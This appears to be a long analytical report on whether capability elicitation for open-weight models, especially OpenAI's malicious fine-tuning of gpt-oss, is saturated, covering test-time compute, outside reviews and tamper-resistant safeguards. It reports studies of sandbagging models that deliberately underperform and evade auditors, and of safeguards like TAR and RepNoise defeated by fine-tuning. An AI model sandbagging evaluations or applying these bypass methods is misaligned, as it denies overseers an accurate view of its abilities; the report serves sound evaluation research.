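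Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability on a test. The other team tried to identify the sandbagging models, both of which were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Training on a single correct example of the test task, repeated many times, fully restored the hidden performance of both.

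However, the example had to come from the right task. One model, called Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. The investigators had no time to set up training for tasks that involve tools, as the hacking challenges do, and they wrongly judged Oak to be harmless. A training run restored Oak's ability after the contest had ended. Anti-refusal training cut refusals to almost zero but did not improve either model's performance, so a model can comply with every request and still perform below its ability.

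Oak also exceeded its supposed ceiling, which was its score with the password. The password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. Some of the difference may come from the researchers using scores on the test itself to choose the best point in training. But a password only brings out what the model can already do when prompted, and as Greenblatt and colleagues warn, fine-tuning can add to that. Recovering 100% of a hidden ability therefore shows that the hiding has been undone, but not that training has brought out everything the model can do.

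Jang and colleagues studied models trained to resist RL. One experiment, based on OpenAI's biology run, used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a simulated search tool. RL improved the ordinary model but worsened a version that held back whenever it saw a sign of testing, although that version learned to search more often. The researchers then trained that version on 2,560 good examples, and within ten training steps its accuracy rose from 80% to 98%, the level the ordinary model had reached with RL.

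On coding tasks, the strongly locked model passed about 20% of test cases, compared with about 65% for the unlocked one. Three RL settings each failed to close most of that gap. In another test, allowing more attempts at each problem did not help, although the same change had restarted progress in Nvidia's stalled model. All of these runs depended on the model producing successes of its own, so their agreement was weak evidence about its ability. Supervised training on good examples restored the hidden coding ability within about 100 steps.

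### Why a distilled model can stop early

When supervised examples come from another model, that model's skill can limit the result. If the teacher solves 60 tasks out of 100 and the student copies it perfectly, mistakes included, the student will also solve 60.

A developer can improve on this by keeping only the successful solutions, as OpenAI did. Suppose the teacher solves a task in one attempt out of four. The developer discards the three failures, so the student trains only on correct work and may become more reliable than its teacher. But if the teacher never solves a task, the developer has no solutions to keep. Harder tasks are therefore more likely to be missing from the student's training.

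OpenAI's supervised examples probably had this bias toward easier problems. The o3 precursor would have failed more often on the harder challenges, and the team used the college-level ones for RL but collected no solutions to them. The final test was at professional level, so the easier examples may be one reason why supervised training added nothing to gpt-oss.

Distillation from a precursor of o3 did not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level, which is also unsurprising. If the trained model was still well below its teacher, something other than the teacher's level limited it, possibly the amount or coverage of the data, the short time spent on the method, or the model itself.

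Greenblatt and colleagues tested a weak teacher by training their locked models on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that was often wrong. The models did better than this teacher but worse than they did when given the password, and adding more of the teacher's solutions did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

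A small teacher is sometimes enough. Jang and colleagues restored the coding ability of their 14-billion-parameter model by training it on solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered for quality. The student already had the skill and only had to be trained to use it again. The teacher's limits are likely to matter more when the student has to learn a new skill. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them, with larger gains from stronger teachers and more data. If a better teacher would raise the student's score, the student has not yet reached its own limit.

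For some tasks no good examples exist. Taylor and colleagues note that this may be true of open-ended research, and that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions can disrupt the way it works. They suggest using RL instead, if the developer can judge the results reliably. That leaves the developer with only one method on the kind of task where comparing it with a second would be most valuable.

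### Agreement at the right level and at the wrong one

Two methods can agree because both have brought out all of the hidden capability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compares fine-tuning with reference-grafting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Reference-grafting measures certain internal signals while the model answers honestly, then sets them to the same values when the model is holding back.

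They tried fine-tuning and reference-grafting on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over repeated runs, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance, depending on the model, and reference-grafting recovered 94% to 101%. The two methods work very differently, and both brought the models back to about the scores they get with the password.

However, reference-grafting used recordings of the model working with the password, which a developer testing an ordinary model would not have. Without these recordings, it recovered only about 28% in a test on hazardous knowledge.

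Le and colleagues then added a stronger defence, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. The ability was still there, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 percentage points of the original ceiling. Without the password, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, and reference-grafting slightly lowered the score.

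A hypothetical model scores 20 with its ability hidden and 90 with the password. A method that recovers 19% of the gap would raise its score to about 33. If fine-tuning and several kinds of internal editing all produced scores in the low thirties or below, the developer might reasonably think that the model could do little more, even though its true score would be nearly 60 points higher.

Le and colleagues cite other work in which attacks tailored to each prompt got past the circuit-breaking defence, though those attacks were meant to make models comply with forbidden requests, not to restore a test score. An attacker who knew of such methods could find an ability that all the tests in this experiment had missed.

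A deliberate lock is an extreme case, and ordinary faults such as a narrow training set seem more likely when a developer tests its own model. Some methods may still bring out part of the ability despite those faults, and the difference in results would alert the developer to a problem. But the experiment shows that several different methods can stop at the same level even when that level is below the model's full capability.

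Developers could test their elicitation methods by hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it. OpenAI, for example, could lock part of gpt-oss's hacking skill behind a password in a copy of the model, then repeat its brief supervised training on that copy. If the training didn't recover the locked skill, its failure to improve the original model would be only weak evidence that the original had no more skill to bring out. If it did, OpenAI would know that the method can uncover skill gpt-oss already has, but not how much new skill it could teach the model.

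## Extra attempts, tools and computation at test time

An attacker can also improve a model's performance without further training by letting it reason for longer, take more steps or start again after a failure. This uses more computation at test time, when the model is working on a task. Testers usually measure this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A fine-tuned model's score depends on how many tokens and attempts testers allow, so a score that has stopped rising under one limit may rise again under a higher one.

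### Training under a length limit

RL runs usually cap the length of each attempt because long attempts use a lot of compute. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) studied how the cap affects small models trained on maths. In one run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, then tested it on competition problems with smaller and larger caps.

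| Token limit during the test | Original model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see training raise the score by 41 points. At higher token limits, the trained model's score stays at 56.5%, which could be mistaken for the most the model can achieve. The original model scores 22 points higher than that with 64,000 tokens, so an attacker with enough computation would do better to skip the training.

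The reversal probably occurred because training gave no reward to an attempt that hit the cap without an answer, which discouraged long reasoning. The trained models rarely used the extra tokens. When the researchers made one continue past its first answer, its score at the 64,000-token limit did not improve. All 18 of their main maths runs, across three model families, showed the same reversal.

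The losses were much smaller outside mathematics. At 64,000 tokens, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap was 2.2 points below the original on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 point below on coding. The losses in hacking and biology might be just as small. OpenAI also took two precautions with gpt-oss, reporting scores from before and after malicious fine-tuning and using the model's highest reasoning setting throughout. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 50.4% on a 2025 mathematics competition at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest. But comparing two versions of a model at one token budget can't show whether their ranking would reverse at a larger one.

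### Repeating, voting and selecting

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Pass@k suits hacking puzzles, where the solver knows when it has found the hidden string, but is less suitable for biology questions, where someone with five different answers may not know which one is right.

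Consensus@k avoids that problem by taking a vote. The model answers a question k times, and its most common answer is the one scored. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it lowers accuracy on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of three is right 65% of the time, but if it picks the right one 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

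In step-by-step best-of-k selection, the model proposes k possible next actions at each step of a single attempt and chooses the one it thinks best. More proposals help only if the model can recognise a good one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found a persistent gap between their ability to produce a good solution and their ability to choose it, which limited their gains from parallel attempts.

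### The results for gpt-oss

METR had asked OpenAI to show how its biology and hacking scores changed with test-time computation, and classed the request as high-urgency. For biology, Wallace and colleagues tried consensus voting on one multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. More votes did not raise the score, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to elicit more capability.

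That conclusion is reasonable for this test, and it suggests that the model mostly repeated the same mistakes across attempts. But voting discards a right answer that comes up only occasionally, so the right answer may still have appeared in some attempts. Simple voting is also hard to apply to questions with free-form answers, such as those on debugging laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss was further behind the experts.

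In hacking, step-by-step selection brought only minor gains, but pass@k on the professional-level challenges kept rising with the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to this trend and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. In the caption of their graph, they use a different target, a professional human level of 50%, and estimate that reaching it would take "hundreds" of attempts.

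### How much the 367 depends on the formula

Their formula, with the result written as a fraction, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^a)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and a describes how much the attempts repeat one another. The attempts are independent when a = 1. If a = 0.3, 100 attempts are equivalent to only about 4 independent ones, perhaps because the model keeps making the same mistake.

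Wallace and colleagues do not give their fitted values of p and a. Suppose p is 0.2. To reach 75%, the chance of failing every time has to fall to 0.25:

0.8^(k^a) = 0.25, so k^a = ln 0.25 / ln 0.8 ≈ 6.21, and k ≈ 6.21^(1/a)

| Value of a | Score after 16 attempts | Attempts to reach 50% | Attempts to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 4 | 7 |
| 0.35 | 44.5% | about 26 | about 185 |
| 0.3 | 40.1% | about 44 | about 440 |

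After 16 attempts, the last two rows are only 4.4 points apart, which measurement error could hide. Yet reaching 75% takes more than twice as many attempts in one row as in the other. According to the model card, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. If the published curve uses the same attempts, the estimate of 367 is about 23 times as many attempts as OpenAI made at each challenge.

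The formula also casts doubt on the caption. Going from 50% to 75% multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/a). If 75% takes 367 attempts, 50% takes about 184 when a = 1 and about 36 when a = 0.3. For 50% to take 200 or more, a would have to be greater than 1, so attempts would have to become more productive as they were repeated, but OpenAI chose the formula to represent diminishing returns. One of the two targets is probably a mistake. If the mistake is in the caption, gpt-oss might reach the professional level in a few dozen attempts.

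No formula can fully make up for the missing attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the standard way of calculating pass@k requires at least k attempts at each task. With fewer attempts, testers have to extrapolate. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that even an unlimited number of tasks, with n attempts at each, would leave pass@k only partly determined for any k above n.

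If a model can solve a task 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, but a 97.5% chance that at least one of 367 will succeed. After 16 failures, testers can't tell this task from an impossible one. The curve in OpenAI's formula approaches 100%, so the formula assumes that no task is impossible. If 30 of 100 challenges were impossible for gpt-oss, it would never reach 75%. But if it could solve many of the challenges 1% of the time, it could reach 75% in fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

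### Who can make hundreds of attempts

Wallace and colleagues argue that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay undetected on a live system. If each failure carries a 2% chance of discovery, the attacker has a 78% chance of staying undetected through 12 failures, but less than a 0.1% chance through 366.

They concede that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for well-resourced attackers in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attacker loses only time and money by failing, such as when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. An attack can also move from a sandbox to a live system. If the target runs software that anyone can obtain, the attacker can make the failed attempts on a private copy and use only the successful method on the live system. The risk of failing on the live system is a stronger deterrent when the difficult part of the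 attack depends on details of the victim's own network.

The cost of computation is unlikely to stop OpenAI's attacker. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the British AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an average cost of about $10 for an attempt limited to 50 million tokens. At that price, 367 attempts cost $3,670, and $1 million would pay for 367 attempts on each of more than 250 targets.

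If pass@k is still rising as k grows, elicitation may be saturated for an attacker who can make only a few attempts, but probably not for one who can work in a sandbox, recognise success and pay for hundreds more. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model has the money, and success is easy to recognise in many hacking tasks. For that attacker, a pass@12 score taken while the curve is still rising understates what more attempts could achieve.

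The same problem affects the claim that none of the added methods would bring gpt-oss level with o3. The model card reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 on the professional challenges at pass@12. In the example with p = 0.2 and a = 0.3, going from 12 attempts to 17 adds 3 points. The gap would remain if o3 also had 17 attempts, but an attacker has no reason to limit gpt-oss to the number of attempts o3 was given.

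### Hacking scores and the token budget

An attacker can also let one attempt run for longer instead of starting again. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested this on their own private hacking tasks. AISI limited attempts to 50 million tokens, and Irregular limited them to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This log-linear pattern looks flat when the budget is plotted on an ordinary linear axis.

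McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models' results on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. They found that all ten were still improving at the token limit, meaning that their scores were rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. This criterion is easy to meet, since each model made 355 attempts and two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would be enough. Still, none of the ten models had clearly levelled off, so a smaller budget is a poor basis for an upper bound on capability.

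The token budget also affects which tasks a model can finish. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. AISI expects scores in this kind of exercise to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so even that budget may not show a model's limit. A zero on a long exercise, such as gpt-oss scored on its simulated networks, may therefore reflect a tight budget as well as a lack of skill.

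These results apply less directly to gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025. AISI found that models released from November 2025 made better use of large token budgets, and that many earlier ones plateaued quickly. But o3, which is older than gpt-oss, was one of the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. A large budget would likely help gpt-oss too, though probably less than it helps the newest models.

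More computation doesn't always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* reports that performance plateaus in longer runs, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but by shrinking amounts. Past a certain length, several fresh attempts were a better use of tokens than one longer attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending raised success unevenly on Cybench, the puzzle collection OpenAI used to decide when to stop training, and brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defending networks.

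The evidence on knowledge questions is mixed. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit on a set of difficult medical conversations from 16,000 to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million added 8.3 points, even when the models weren't told whether their answers were right. They gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, so some of that gain may have come from repeated guesses. The medical result makes it plausible that voting brought little or no gain in OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI's result can't replace tests of longer reasoning or research.

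Solving a few more tasks could change whether a model is released. The developer in the invented example had 5 points of margin left after allowing for a longer training run. If the model solved another 8 of the 100 tasks with a larger token budget, as the AISI result suggests recent models might, its score would cross the threshold without any further training.

### Simple scaffolds and the advice OpenAI declined

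Large budgets help only if the scaffold lets the model use them. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold replaced earlier parts of a long attempt with summaries. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo results show that a new scaffold can make a very large difference.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, giving the model little more than a browser or a terminal. They cite work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance by keeping track of progress and delegating parts of a task to other agents. They also suggest that further gains could come from specialist software, combinations of several models and best-of-N selection, in which another model judges N candidate answers. The model card describes the hacking scores as likely lower bounds because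 better scaffolding could raise them substantially, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to have estimated the worst case.

OpenAI's outside reviewers recommended applying best-of-N to all the evaluations and labelled this high-urgency. OpenAI declined, saying that it had done some scaffolding experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from full reruns. The minor gains from step-by-step selection support that expectation for hacking. They are much weaker evidence about biology, where a judge could compare complete answers to the free-form questions that voting doesn't suit. That experiment would not have been large, since the two protocol-debugging tests used 108 and 52 questions, and 16 answers to each would have meant judging 2,560 answers.

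## Attempts and reviews by independent teams

OpenAI ran all the training experiments on gpt-oss described so far. Its staff chose the puzzles, built the scaffolds and decided when to stop, so anything they overlooked could have lowered every score. Outsiders can check for this by reviewing the method on paper, testing the developer's fine-tuned model, or fine-tuning the original model themselves.

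### What each kind of outside work can find

In a methodology review, outside experts assess how a developer ran its tests but do no elicitation of their own. They might notice that the training data lacks practice in an important skill, that a test contains errors, or that nobody separated refusals from wrong answers. They can't tell how much a fault lowered the score without an experiment. For example, a reviewer might suspect that a model that scored 52 could have scored 63, but somebody would have to retrain the model to find out.

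Outsiders who test the tuned model can bring their own tasks, prompts and scaffolds. They may find a skill that the developer's tests never covered, or get more out of the model with better tools. However, they still depend on the developer's fine-tuning. If that training left out an important skill, the model will perform poorly and the testers won't know whether the cause is the model or the training.

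Having a second team fine-tune the model independently is the only direct test of whether another team could get further. If the second team scores higher, the first team missed something. An equal or lower score is harder to interpret, because the second team may have had less skill, time or data. In the sandbagging contest described earlier, the investigators wrongly cleared the model Oak partly because they had no time to set up training on tasks that use tools.

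### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its malicious fine-tuning: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and scaffolds, and results from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the research team.

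The reviewers commented before the main experiment, and according to METR, OpenAI ran malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' recommendations. They could therefore influence the training, but the transcripts they studied came from o4-mini and would not have shown any weakness peculiar to gpt-oss.

OpenAI also required each of the reviewers' recommendations to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. This makes sense for a company preparing a release, but an attacker has no such deadline. A proposal to give the model three months of training on newly collected laboratory records, for example, would have been out of scope.

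OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as high-urgency. Some of the 11 changed the experiments. OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, created a new test whose questions were not available online, tried a stronger scaffold for hacking, and checked its training settings with other researchers in the company. Others only clarified the write-up, for example its description of the attacker and of the human experts used for comparison, and so could not have raised the model's score.

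OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations, including one to use best-of-N selection more widely. Another was to drop ProtocolQA, a test of debugging published laboratory protocols, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it gave a signal that no other test did.

The third was to measure how well an open model could do the tasks that closed models refuse. An attacker might use a stronger closed model for most of a project and gpt-oss for the parts the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the measurement would reveal little about real malicious ones. That is a fair objection to the measurement, but it doesn't settle how much an attacker could gain from combining the two models.

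### METR's recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, three requests for information and one on mitigation. It marked six as high-urgency.

| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed problems that had inflated the scores and reran all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
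| Plot biology and hacking scores against test-time computation | Published plots, which METR credits as covering one evaluation |
| State what compute, expertise and data a low-resource attacker has | Defined the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only anti-refusal training |
| Give clear, justified criteria for High capability | Described the decision as holistic and did not publish the criteria |

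METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. Its table lists 8 of the 17 recommendations as implemented, although METR says OpenAI counted 9. OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. The review therefore did more to improve OpenAI's training and reporting than to widen the range of skills OpenAI tested.

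The reviewers came closest to testing whether elicitation was saturated when they requested more biology data. METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The reviewers identified a possible gap in the training, but OpenAI chose how to fill it. The model's failure to reach the expert level afterwards therefore does not show what an outside team with different data could have done.

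METR's figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's totals. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 urgent ones, then SecureBio and Kang made only 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged similar suggestions or classified them differently. OpenAI explains why it declined three urgent recommendations but does not describe the other eight it did not act on, so outsiders can't judge whether any of them would have raised the score.

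### The unpublished criteria and METR's independence

METR recommended that OpenAI clarify which expert scores a model would have to beat to be classed as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. OpenAI lists the recommendation as implemented, saying it clarified the criteria.

METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before the tests. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share any updates with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

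Because the thresholds are missing, a reviewer who suspects that the training fell four points short of the model's full capability also can't tell whether those points would have changed the decision.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says this process did not alter its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it removed one passage, about differences between the early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The passage concerned the High thresholds, so readers can't find out what the draft said about them. METR disclosed the edit, and its published account still criticises OpenAI, so the approval process evidently allowed some disagreement.

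### No known outside tuning before release

SecureBio also tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned. According to OpenAI, SecureBio used standard benchmarks, long biological design tasks, challenges for AI agents and manual red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful help out of a model. SecureBio placed the tuned model between DeepSeek R1 and o3. Its tests could have uncovered skills that OpenAI's tests missed, but not skills that the model had failed to learn in OpenAI's training.

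Neither OpenAI's model card nor METR's account mentions any outside team that fine-tuned gpt-oss before its release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone has reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, and they cite only OpenAI's publications for it. The public evidence for the claim that other teams would add little therefore consists of advice on OpenAI's method and a test of the model that OpenAI had trained.

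Anyone has been able to make an independent attempt since the weights became public, and Casper and colleagues put downloads at more than 3 million a month. If someone finds a much better training method, OpenAI can take it into account for its next model but can't withdraw this one.

A developer could get such evidence earlier by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe fine-tuning interfaces, which let customers train a model without receiving its weights, and gated access for a small group. During these stages, a few outside teams could try to beat the developer's score. They would lack OpenAI's unpublished RL methods, so they might do worse than OpenAI in hacking, where it concentrated on RL. They might do better in biology if they had good laboratory data.

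### Safeguards that a second team defeated

Research on tamper-resistant safeguards offers some evidence of what a second team can find. These safeguards are changes to a model meant to stop later fine-tuning from restoring a dangerous ability. A safeguard's developers test it by trying to restore the ability with fine-tuning, and if the model's score stays low, they conclude that the safeguard works. As with gpt-oss, that conclusion depends on whether the fine-tuning was good enough.

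In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a safeguard that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They tested it on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, and on which random guessing scores about 25%. In an early version of the paper, they claimed resistance to 5,000 training steps (updates of the model's parameters) and 28 attackers. In a later version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and up to 26 attackers.

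Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, then tested the released model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original attacks, each lasting 1,000 steps, with five random seeds. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added.

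The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the first team had reported its results accurately, but it had run too few attacks to see how much the scores varied. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a single run will miss the weakness 70% of the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only about 17% of the time.

Qi and colleagues also found that a modest change to the training settings made the attack succeed consistently. They suspect TAR worked largely by making the first few updates so large that they damaged the model. If so, the low score after training would have come from a failed training run, even though the knowledge was still there. Supporting this explanation, training on harmless biology, which TAR was supposed to leave intact, also restored much of the hazardous biology score.

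Qi and colleagues raised the score of one earlier version of the protected model without any further training. It scored at about the level of guessing in the standard test, which records only which answer letter the model favours. It scored above 45% when they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

The number of attacks in the original study also overstated their variety. For biology, 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The paper's main table reported the average score, but a real attacker would keep the best result. If 27 attacks score 25% and one scores 60%, the average is only 26%. The first team had found one form of fine-tuning that largely defeated TAR, but did not stress this in its claims.

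Another safeguard, RepNoise, had similar problems. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, but their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and tried five random seeds, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates produced models almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. The attacks became even more consistent when the team used a common training library instead of the developers' software.

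### Wider searches in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added safeguards. It used nine kinds of attack, with 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. A harmfulness score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests. Every model scored above 0.74 in its worst case while losing at most 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

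TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. Some of this drop came from failing to give answers in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also showed that a safeguard's apparent strength can depend heavily on the attack. They adjusted a safeguard called Booster to resist a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the training examples were harmful. On one Qwen model, the adjusted safeguard cut harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every version they tested.

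These scores mainly measure compliance, so they are little help in judging how much new skill an attacker could add. A second team that looks only at compliance can also overstate the danger. Hossain and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model without Booster and with no limit on how much general ability it could lose. The harshest training cut its general score from 59% to 18%. A model weakened this much may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

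Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Safeguard papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps when independent teams test them.

### Models trained on filtered data

Developers can also remove hazardous documents before the model is first trained, as OpenAI did with some biology material for gpt-oss. An attacker then has to teach the model something new. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, of fine-tuning.

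In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues re-tested data filtering on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Before the attack, they rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters, which changed how quickly it learned but not its answers.

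A model with two parameters shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is a × b. The output is 4 both when a and b are 2 and when a is 8 and b is 0.5. In ordinary gradient training, each parameter moves in proportion to the size of the other, so a small step changes the output in proportion to a² + b². That is 8 in the first case and 64.25 in the second, so the second version learns about eight times as fast.

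Rosati and colleagues trained each model for 293 steps on biology questions from WMDP and repeated each attack three times. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rescaling closed the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions, and 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. When the researchers rescaled the unfiltered model in the opposite direction, it learned more slowly, and its held-out score fell to 42.7%, below the original filtered model's score.

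Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no protection once scaling is taken into account. The held-out scores support a weaker conclusion, because the rescaled model was still 6 points behind and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. Held-out scores are a better guide than training scores to what an attacker would gain, since a model can memorise its training questions. The experiment does show that a team can mistake slow learning for missing capability, and that a change that needs few resources can reveal the mistake, but it leaves open the score at which either model would stop improving with more training.

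Results from biology models also suggest that filtering delays an attacker more than it reduces the capability the attacker can eventually reach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more computation.

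A newer method adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to do worse on medical text while it learned everything else. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. This figure comes from the method's inventors, as the first figures for TAR did, so it is provisional until another team tests it. Even a twentyfold increase may not deter a rich attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack cost $50, twenty times as much fine-tuning would cost $1,000.

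We can't estimate from these cases how likely a second team would be to get further with gpt-oss. Researchers are more likely to publish a re-test when it overturns a claim, so the published record probably exaggerates how often that happens. TAR was also designed to disrupt fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI was trying to make fine-tuning work. The teams attacking TAR knew how much there was to recover because they knew what the model had scored before it was protected, but nobody has such a figure for gpt-oss.

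The errors behind the overturned results could still happen in a developer's own tests. A developer can run too few seeds, keep to familiar settings or use faulty training software, whatever result it hopes for. A second team that writes its own software and chooses its own settings might catch these errors.

### Using overlap to estimate what both teams missed

When two teams tune the same model independently, the number of tasks they both solve offers a clue to how many others the model could solve that neither team has elicited. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then later count how many in a second catch have marks. Applying this method to elicitation is only an illustration here, not an established practice in AI testing.

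Suppose one team gets the model to solve 20 tasks and another gets it to solve 18. If they have 9 in common, the first team has solved half of the second team's tasks. If it has also solved half of all the tasks that the model could be made to solve, the total is 40. In general:

estimated total = (first team's tasks × second team's tasks) / tasks in common

| Tasks in common | Tasks solved by at least one team | Estimated total | Estimated tasks missed by both |
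|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| 9 | 29 | 40 | 11 |

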